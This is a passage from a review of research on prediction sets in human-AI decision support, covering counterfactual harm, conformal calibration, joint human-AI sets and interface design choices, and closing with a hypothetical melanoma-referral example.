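| Net effect of freedom | −20 | +73 |

When people may answer outside the set, they gain a right answer on 40% of the sets that omit it and lose one on 7% of the sets that contain it. At 90% coverage, this lowers their overall accuracy, because sets that contain the right answer are nine times as common as sets that omit it. With these rates, requiring people to answer from the set gives higher accuracy whenever coverage is above about 86%.

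Real people may gain even less from being allowed to answer outside the set. In the deferral experiment by Babbar and colleagues, people shown misleading sets were right at most 7% of the time, so requiring them to choose from the set would have prevented few right answers.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a series of linked decisions. In the experiment, 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a forest fire by putting out one burning tile at a time. An AI agent scored the tiles, and players could choose only among those with scores close to the best. With the best setting, players earned 29.65% more reward than people who could choose any burning tile, and 2.31% more than the agent playing alone. The 2.31% gain may be exaggerated, because the team apparently chose the best of many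 settings using the same games. The experiment had no lenient version, in which players would see the same suggestions but could choose any burning tile, so it can't show whether they would have done better or worse that way.

### When the person knows better

The photographs suited a strict system because the classifier and the participants had the same information, and the calibration photographs came from the same collection as the others.

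In many jobs, though, people have information the model doesn't. The paper on the fire game gives the example of a sports scout's impressions of a player. A strict system lets people use that information only to choose between the members of the set. In the earlier tick-bite example, where the set left out Lyme disease, the doctor would have to make 20 mistakes under a strict system instead of 9.

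A strict system also prevents people from answering outside the set when the model is failing. With the kidney disease models whose coverage collapsed in Boston, a doctor using a strict system could have diagnosed at most a quarter of the patients correctly.

Tuning a system only for accuracy adds a further risk, because it treats all mistakes as equally serious. The system may leave a rare but dangerous disease out of its sets, since including the disease would make many sets longer and it is seldom the right answer. If the set leaves it out, a strict system prevents the doctor from following it up.

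### Better on average, worse for someone

Even a system that raises average accuracy can make some decisions worse. Counterfactual harm occurs when a person gets a case wrong with the system that she would have got right alone. Suppose one person labels ten photographs:

| Photographs | Alone | Right answer in the set | With the strict system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Right | Yes | Right |
| 7 | Right | No | Wrong |
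| 8 and 9 | Wrong | Yes | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Yes | Wrong |

Her accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the system harms her decision on photograph 7. If the photographs were patients, the seventh would have been better off with the doctor working alone, and the improved diagnoses of the eighth and ninth would not help him.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* shows how to estimate this harm before anyone uses the system. If counterfactual monotonicity holds, a strict system does harm only when the person would have been right alone and the set misses the right answer. In the example, that is one case in ten. The weaker assumption is only that people do no worse on average when the set contains the right answer, so it allows more harm. Without help, the person makes three mistakes on the nine photographs whose sets contain the right answer.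 With the system, she could make up to three mistakes on other photographs among those nine, which she would have got right alone. Together with the one case above, the harm could be as high as four in ten. On real data, the gap between the two limits was often large.

The paper then limits the harm with conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that can cap the average of other kinds of loss besides missed answers. It works as follows:

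1. Collect n calibration cases with both the right answer and the answer a person gave without help.
2. For each possible threshold, count the cases in which the person was right but the set would have missed the right answer. Call this number k.
3. Accept only thresholds for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no higher than the chosen cap.

With 99 calibration cases and a cap of 5%, k can be at most 4. With a cap of 1%, k must be 0, and no threshold passes at that cap if there are fewer than 99 cases. If counterfactual monotonicity holds, the expected harm stays below the cap, averaged over calibration data and new cases. The designer can then choose the threshold with the highest accuracy among those that pass.

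The team tested this using 145 people's unaided answers to distorted photographs, five classifiers, and a model of how people choose from sets. Every system that actually narrowed people's choices caused some harm. Capping harm at 1% excluded the most accurate systems, which meant some loss of accuracy, although the paper shows the trade-off only as a graph. The same pattern appeared when real people answered with strict sets.

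A cap on average harm can still let most of the harm fall on one group of patients. It also counts every mistake equally, however serious.

Lenient systems can also cause counterfactual harm. In the deferral experiment, misleading sets caused it even though people were free to give any answer. But with a lenient system, people who are sure of an answer can still give it when the set omits it.

### Sets built around a person's mistakes

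Tuning the error rate finds the best conformal sets, but other sets can be better. In an example from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024), put here in terms of animals, 100 photographs look alike to the model. It gives each a 40% chance of showing a fox, 35% a dog and 25% a wolf, and these figures are correct. A person working alone guesses at random when she sees a fox. She recognizes dogs and wolves 60% of the time and otherwise calls them foxes. If she keeps the same proportions when the set removes some labels, she gets this many photographs right:

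| Set | Foxes (40) | Dogs (35) | Wolves (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| fox, dog | 20 | 21 | 0 | 41 |
| fox, dog, wolf | 13 | 21 | 15 | 49 |
| dog, wolf | 0 | 35 | 25 | 60 |

The best set leaves out "fox", the most likely animal, because that label misleads her. The usual conformal methods can't produce this set because they add labels in order of the model's ranking. The set improves accuracy overall but also causes harm, since it corrects 24 mistakes and turns 13 right answers into wrong ones. Its coverage is only 60%.

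De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case when there are many labels. Even guaranteeing a reasonable approximation is NP-hard. They instead propose a greedy method that builds a set one label at a time, adding whichever label gives the highest estimated accuracy. The method does this with only the model's top label available, then with the top two, and so on, and returns the best set it has found. The estimated accuracy of this set is never lower than that of a conformal set based on the same ranking.

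The greedy method can't find the best set in the fox example. A person given only one label is right as often as that label is, so the method always adds the model's most likely label first. It would end up with all three animals, as conformal prediction would. The method helps when the label to remove is less likely than the one it is confused with. Suppose instead the person confuses foxes and dogs half the time but always recognizes wolves. The greedy method would return {fox, wolf}, and she would get 65 photographs right, compared with an average of 62.5 when she sees all three animals. But she would mislabel all 35 dogs, half of which she would have got right on her own.

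De Toni and colleagues tested both kinds of set on simulated people, modelled on real people's mistakes with the same collection of distorted photographs:

| Level of distortion | Alone | Best conformal sets | Greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Second lowest | 85.9% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Second highest | 77.1% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| Highest | 60.3% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

The greedy sets improved on the conformal ones by at most 1.4 percentage points. The greedy method also used an exact model of how the simulated people chose, which would not be available in practice. With real people, the gain could easily disappear. It seems too small to justify giving up the coverage guarantee, especially when nobody can answer outside the set.

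### Letting the person answer first

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, propose that the person should write the first list. The system then removes her least likely answers and adds likely ones she missed. A designer who wants to protect her judgement can set a lower threshold for keeping her answers than for adding new ones.

Suppose a doctor hears about a tick bite and lists Lyme disease and ringworm. The model gives eczema 60%, Lyme disease 20% and ringworm 5%. If the final set keeps diagnoses she listed that have at least 10% and adds others that have at least 50%, it is {eczema, Lyme disease}. An ordinary conformal set with a threshold of 30% would contain only eczema.

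The method calibrates the two thresholds on different past cases. It sets the threshold for her own answers using cases in which her list contained the right answer, so that the system removes that answer no more than, say, 5% of the time. It sets the threshold for new answers using cases in which her list missed the right answer, so that the system adds it at least, say, 80% of the time. The first threshold protects right answers she thought of herself, including those based on information the model lacks.

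Noorani and colleagues measured the coverage and size of the final sets, but not which answers people would choose from them. The guarantee depends on people continuing to write the same kinds of list. A doctor who learns that the system fills the gaps may start listing fewer diseases. A second version of the method adjusts the thresholds after each case, but it needs the right answer to that case before the next one. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) considers longer exchanges, in which the model responds several times during one case. Calibrating in advance is infeasible in these exchanges because each response can change what the person does next.

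### Who is responsible when the right answer was not on offer?

A strict system with 95% coverage forces about 50 wrong diagnoses in every 1,000 patients. The doctor might have diagnosed some of these patients correctly, but she had no way to record the right answer, so it would be unfair to blame her for the mistakes. The people who chose the error rate and forbade other answers should be held responsible, and a hospital that uses such a system should say so in advance.

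The question of whether people may answer outside the set is more pressing when the set contains only one answer. A strict system, which accepts only answers in the set, then leaves a doctor nothing to decide, and her name would be on a diagnosis that the model made alone. As models improve and more sets contain a single answer, a strict system would come close to full automation while appearing to have a person in charge.

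Straitouri and colleagues compare their system to the automatic controls that restrict what a pilot can do in normal flight, and add that an expert may need to be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. An off switch would let a doctor give an answer outside the set when she is sure of it, but she would again have to judge when the set is wrong, which the strict rule was meant to make unnecessary. She might judge well if she had to make some effort to switch the system off, such as writing down a reason, because she would then probably do so only with strong evidence. No experiment appears to have tested this.

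A strict system is a sensible choice for sorting large numbers of ordinary photographs if someone regularly checks its coverage. The evidence for strict systems comes from lay people labelling one collection of pictures and playing one game, which is far too little to justify forbidding a doctor from giving a diagnosis outside the set. Doctors should be able to answer outside the set, and hospitals should record how often this happens and how often those answers are right.

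## Which other design choices could keep reliance in proportion?

People who are free to choose an answer outside a set have to notice when the set misses the right one, and physicians seem to be poor at this even when asked to check. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 physicians in Japan 20 written cases, each with an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses. Half the lists left out the right diagnosis. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for every case, whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list. They said yes in 87 of the 100 judgments where it was on the list, and in 64 of the 100 where it was not.

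The question was meant to make physicians match their trust to the system's reliability. Those who answered it got 41.5% of the cases right, compared with 46% for the others. The 95% interval for the difference ranges from a gain of about 4 percentage points to a loss of about 13, so a large benefit is unlikely. Physicians who judged a list correctly were also more likely to get the diagnosis right, but this doesn't show that judging lists helps, because anyone who knows the diagnosis can look for it on the list.

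The physicians never learned whether their judgements were correct, so the study tested a reminder rather than a training course. Longer training has not been shown to work better so far. The physicians in Pakistan who did much worse with faulty ChatGPT advice had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. That trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

### Feedback on past errors

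Feedback could teach people how often prediction sets omit the correct answer and what misleading sets look like. However, everyone in the first experiment by Cresswell and colleagues got such feedback, and no experiment appears to have compared prediction sets with and without it.

Learning a system's coverage from experience is slow. Over 50 cases, a person can expect 5 misses at 90% coverage and 10 at 80%. Even if she counted the misses carefully and used the best cut-off to distinguish the two coverage levels, she would pick the wrong one by chance about one time in six. Early cases can also be misleading. The mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* opened with ten correct suggestions, which may have misled participants.

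A trainer could fill the practice cases with misleading sets. People would get more practice in recognising these sets but might conclude that they are common, so the trainer would also have to state the real rate. In medicine, feedback can also be unrepresentative, because patients who come back with a confirmed diagnosis may differ from those who don't.

### Showing the order and the probabilities

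Hiding the model's ranking probably made people less accurate on the emotion task, but people who see a ranking may neglect the lower-ranked options. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 26 people who saw sets sorted by the model's confidence said they trusted the predictions, and half of them said they focused on the top suggestions.

*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) models an algorithm that ranks the options and shows the top k to a person, who picks one. If she takes the algorithm's order as the truth, the two together are always less accurate than the algorithm alone, whatever k is, because she adds occasional errors but no information of her own. This is an extreme case, since real people rarely ignore everything they know. With weaker anchoring, it may still be best to show fewer options, sometimes only one.

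Probabilities give a person more information than a ranking, and if they are calibrated, she can weigh them against the harm each mistake would do. But Hullman and colleagues expect that people who round high probabilities up to certainty would vary their decisions more if they were shown sets instead. For example, a doctor who sees "eczema 85%" might treat every such patient for eczema, but might sometimes order a test if she sees "eczema, ringworm".

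The experiments with sets don't settle whether showing probabilities would help, because the top-10 lists with softmax values that Zhang and colleagues tested also differed from the sets in length and coverage. Clinicians may also not welcome probabilities. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, observed and interviewed 12 clinicians who tried several forms of AI support. The clinicians disliked both probabilistic language and layered interfaces, so hiding the numbers behind a click might not help. But people can use a number well even if they dislike it, and the interviews did not test how well these clinicians used probabilities.

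*Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) proposes something between a plain set and a list of probabilities. An ordinary set excludes every rejected answer at the same confidence level, such as 95%. A fuzzy set gives each answer its own degree of exclusion, so a doctor could see that the data count strongly against psoriasis but only weakly against ringworm. It is not known how people would interpret these degrees.

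### The best support depends on the task

Cohen and colleagues compared several additions to a single AI answer on visual puzzles and law-school admission questions. In both experiments, the AI answered six in ten questions correctly and each group had 20 people. The table shows how often people followed the AI's right answers and how often they replaced a wrong answer with the right one.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Puzzles: followed when right | Puzzles: corrected when wrong | Law questions: followed when right | Law questions: corrected when wrong |
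|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all options | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

On the law questions, explanations helped people follow good answers and correct bad ones. The explanation group was significantly more accurate than every other group, including one that read explanations written by experts. On the puzzles, people with explanations corrected the fewest mistakes.

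One possible reason is that a reader can check a written argument against a written question, while a description of a visual pattern may be as hard to check as the puzzle is to solve. This would fit five earlier studies with 731 people in total, summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task.

The evidence for the puzzles is weaker. The differences in corrections narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Also, the explanations and probabilities came from different AI systems, rather than from the same model as on the law questions, so the two groups faced different mistakes.

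Cohen and colleagues also calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5% if the system had automatically accepted the AI's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were far apart, and kept the person's answer otherwise. The people who saw the probabilities were 60.5% accurate. No one used this policy live, and it takes many decisions away from the person. These experiments all used single answers, so it remains open whether the members of a set should be shown with reasons or by name only.

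### Wording the coverage statement

Giving users some accuracy figure is probably better than giving them none. After 20 cases, the physicians in the study by Sakamoto and colleagues estimated the accuracy of the AI's lists at anywhere from 10% to 80%, though the lists had contained the right diagnosis half the time.

People may not act on an AI's accuracy figure even when it is correct. In the smallest experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people read that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI was anywhere near as accurate on these puzzles, they would have solved many more by always following it.

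No one appears to have compared wordings of a coverage figure. Hullman and colleagues recommend telling practitioners what the guarantee depends on. A clinic might write: "We checked 200 recent photographs from this clinic, and the list contained the final diagnosis for 183. A condition that is not listed may still be present." This wording reports the results for past patients without guaranteeing the result for the next one. But it is longer than "90% sure", so busy doctors may skip it, and the clinic has to repeat the check when its patients or cameras change.

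### Withholding long or doubtful sets

Sets of about 91 labels did not help people with hard corrupted pictures, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding such sets may be better. This would spare people a lot of reading but do little to protect them from misleading sets. The next table combines Zhang and colleagues' figures for 25,000 undamaged photographs, and the numbers of misses are approximate.

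| Labels in the set | Photographs | Sets that miss the right label | Share that miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 13,967 | 545 | 3.9% |
| 2 to 15 | 6,849 | 370 | 5.4% |
| More than 15 | 4,184 | 102 | 2.4% |

Withholding every set with more than 15 labels would remove about 100 misleading sets and more than 4,000 that contain the right label. About nine in ten of the misleading sets would stay on display, and over half of those have at most one label. Other models and conformal methods could show a different pattern, so a designer should make this table for their own system before choosing a rule based on length.

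A designer who wants to withhold misleading sets needs a separate way to predict which sets will mislead. Even with those sets withheld, people may do worse than they would alone, as clinicians did in a study by Jabbour and colleagues. A real system would also identify wrong predictions less reliably than that experiment did.

Another option is to shorten the set by using broader labels. *Conformal Structured Prediction* (2024) describes a method that limits how many labels a set may use and replaces groups of similar labels with a category, so that "dog" could stand for a dozen breeds. The coverage guarantee still holds, because a category counts as containing everything under it. But a category may be too vague to act on, as when "skin infection" covers conditions that need different drugs.

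### Asking for the person's own answer first

Asking people to answer before they see the model's output is a cognitive forcing function, an intervention that interrupts the habit of accepting advice. In one-off decisions, such functions have reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations have, according to *AI Watchdog*. But three of them failed, especially among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

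Answering first does not stop people from moving their final answer towards the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, participants estimated a percentage from tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and gave a final one. On average, each extra point in their own estimate raised the final one by 0.55 points, and each extra point in the AI's raised it by 0.44. Giving the AI nearly half the weight isn't overreliance in itself, since averaging two equally good estimates is sensible. But the AI's estimate influenced participants whether it would improve or worsen their own, which is worrying. This influence was stronger under time pressure.

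The order still matters in some settings. *First Impressions* (2026) found that an AI summary of consumer reviews influenced people's opinions more when they saw it before the reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence whether people read them first or second.

Reducing the AI's influence helps only if its advice is poor. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis with an AI system, clinicians scored 85% when they consulted the AI first, 82% when they worked through the case before consulting it, and 75% without it. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but clinicians who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians who had already committed to an answer may have given its advice too little weight.

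People also tend to find the most effective forcing functions frustrating or cumbersome, according to the review of earlier work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). All this evidence comes from single answers, summaries or conversations. No experiment appears to have shown people the same prediction sets before and after they gave their own answer.

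### Sets that the person starts and the AI completes

Noorani and colleagues state formally what the AI may do to a list that the person writes first. Let H be her list, C the final set and Y the right answer. The final sets must meet two requirements:

P(Y is not in C, given that Y is in H) ≤ ε

P(Y is in C, given that Y is not in H) ≥ 1 − δ

The number ε limits how often the AI may remove a right answer from a person's list. Noorani and colleagues call such a removal counterfactual harm, although the person could still give that answer if allowed to choose from outside the set. When the person's list is missing the right answer, the AI must add it at least a fraction 1 − δ of the time.

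Among all the sets that meet both requirements, they look for those that are shortest on average. They prove that these sets come from two thresholds on one score, 1 minus the probability of the answer. An answer on her list stays if its score is at most b, and any other answer enters if its score is at most a. The true probabilities are unknown, so in practice the model's own values take their place. The thresholds come from past cases:

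1. For each past case, record the person's list, the right answer and the score the model gives that answer.
2. Take the n₁ cases in which her list contained the right answer and sort their scores. The score in position ⌈(n₁ + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ is b.
3. Take the n₂ cases in which her list missed it and sort their scores. The score in position ⌈(n₂ + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ is a.

Suppose a doctor's lists contained the right diagnosis in 79 past cases and missed it in 19. With ε = 5% and δ = 20%, b is the 76th lowest of the 79 scores and a is the 16th lowest of the 19. Good doctors have few past misses, but a guarantee to recover 95% of missed diagnoses needs at least 19. A doctor who misses one diagnosis in ten would therefore need about 190 labelled cases.

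The table shows some of the results, with coverage followed by the average number of answers. Noorani and colleagues matched the coverage of the ordinary conformal sets to that of the joint sets as closely as they could.

| Task | Starting list | Joint set | Ordinary conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily distorted photographs | 80%, 2.00 | 90%, 1.49 | 91%, 1.65 |
| Mildly distorted photographs | 93%, 1.00 | 98%, 1.43 | 98%, 2.27 |
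| Medical diagnosis with GPT-4o | 71%, 1.00 | 90%, 2.84 | 88%, 4.64 |
| Medical diagnosis with GPT-5 | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.59 | 91%, 1.76 |

No one wrote a list for these tests. For the photographs, the team pooled labels that several people had given earlier and took the most common ones, which probably makes a better list than one person would write. The diagnosis lists came from a rule-based program and synthetic patients. A person's list may also matter less as the model improves. In the last two rows, the list shortened the sets by 1.8 answers with GPT-4o but by less than 0.2 with GPT-5.

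Two systems with equal coverage can miss the right answer in different cases. Suppose a doctor's list contains the right diagnosis for 800 of 1,000 patients. A joint system that keeps 95% of these diagnoses and recovers 70% of the rest includes the right diagnosis for 760 + 140 = 900 patients. An ordinary system could also reach 900, with 740 + 160. The joint system would contradict the doctor less often when she is right but help her less often when she is wrong.

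### Several rounds of proposals

Calibrating on past lists does not work for exchanges with several rounds, so in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* the same team adjusts the thresholds after every problem. In each round, the person gives a list and a message, and the AI replies with a set and a message. The person decides when to stop, and the right answer is then revealed.

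The users first choose a rule for when the AI has spoiled a right answer. Suppose a doctor lists Lyme disease in the first round and drops it in the second. If the rule protects only her current list, it would allow the AI to leave Lyme disease out from then on. Protecting everything she has ever listed would rule this out but make the sets longer. A similar rule defines when the AI has failed to supply an answer she missed.

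Let τ be the threshold for answers that the first rule protects. It stays fixed during a problem. Afterwards, E is 1 if the AI left out a protected right answer in any round and 0 if it did not, and the threshold changes to

τ_new = max(0, τ + η(E − ε)),

where η is a step size. With η = 0.1 and ε = 5%, τ rises by 0.095 after a spoiled problem, which lets more answers stay, and falls by 0.005 after any other. One spoiled problem therefore balances 19 good ones. The threshold for adding missed answers changes in the same way, with its own target δ.

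After T problems, the share of spoiled problems is at most ε + (1 + η)/(ηT), however the person behaves. With these values, the limit is 16% after 100 problems and about 6% after 1,000, so it offers little protection at first. The limit also applies to the share of all problems, while the one-round requirement counts only those in which her list was right. If her lists contain the right answer half the time, a limit of 5% of all problems allows the AI to spoil 10% of her right lists.

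The team tested this version with 50 people, who counted shapes in cluttered pictures. Each person saw a picture for one second and guessed a range of three consecutive numbers. They then saw the AI's set and the picture again for half a second, and revised their range. After seeing a second set, they gave a final range. Each person did this 20 times with one of three versions of the system.

In one version, people who began with the right number in their range dropped it 5.1% of the time when the AI's set included it and 35.3% when it didn't. In another, people who began without the right number added it 35.8% of the time when the AI's set included it and 6.4% when it didn't. These gaps may exaggerate the AI's influence, because the AI probably left out the right number more often on confusing pictures, where people would have wavered anyway.

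Comparing the versions is safer, because the team assigned people to them at random. People abandoned right answers more often with the version that had a looser limit on spoiling them, and recovered from mistakes more often with the version that had a stricter target for adding missed answers. Each version had only about 17 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain. No group worked without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether the system made people more accurate overall. The limits apply to the sets and carry over only partly to people's decisions, since people who had missed the right number usually failed to adopt it even when the AI supplied it.

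### A worked choice for remote skin diagnosis

In a hypothetical clinic, a doctor diagnoses skin conditions from photographs and can also read what patients write about their symptoms. Of every 1,000 patients, 20 have melanoma. The AI system's designer calibrates melanoma separately so that the prediction sets list it for 19 of these 20 patients, but as a result the sets also list it for 281 patients who don't have it.

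When melanoma is in the set, the patient has it 19 times in 300, or about 6% of the time. Suppose missing a melanoma causes a loss of 100 and a referral a loss of 2. The doctor should then refer anyone whose chance of melanoma is above 2%, which includes all 300. Referring them costs 600, while referring none of them costs 1,900. Several of the options above would make her less likely to do this:

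| Option | Attraction | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by probability | She sees the likeliest diagnosis at once | Melanoma is usually near the bottom, where she may ignore it |
| Withhold long sets | She saves time | Adding melanoma lengthens sets, so many of the withheld ones would carry the warning |
| Feedback after every case | She learns how reliable the sets are | About 94% of the warnings turn out to be false alarms, so she may stop heeding them |
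| Joint sets with a separate promise for melanoma | The AI catches melanomas she overlooked | A promise to catch 95% needs at least 19 past melanomas that doctors left off their lists |

A reasonable compromise would be to ask the doctor for one or two diagnoses before she sees the set, then add the AI's ordinary set to her list. The AI then never removes a right answer from her list, and the combined list covers melanoma at least as well as the set alone. This method needs no calibration data on her mistakes. The combined list will be longer, so the designer could merge harmless growths into one label. The display could put the most urgent condition first, with advice to refer the patient or ask for a closer photograph. The doctor could also get a yearly count of the melanomas found through referrals, which would show why the false alarms are worth accepting.

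Asking for the doctor's own diagnosis first is the most doubtful part of this design. It protects what she learned from the patient's message, but it takes time, and *From Tool to Teammate* suggests that it could make her next steps worse. The clinic could test this by randomly assigning doctors to write their diagnoses before or after seeing the set, then comparing how many melanomas each group refers and how long each case takes.
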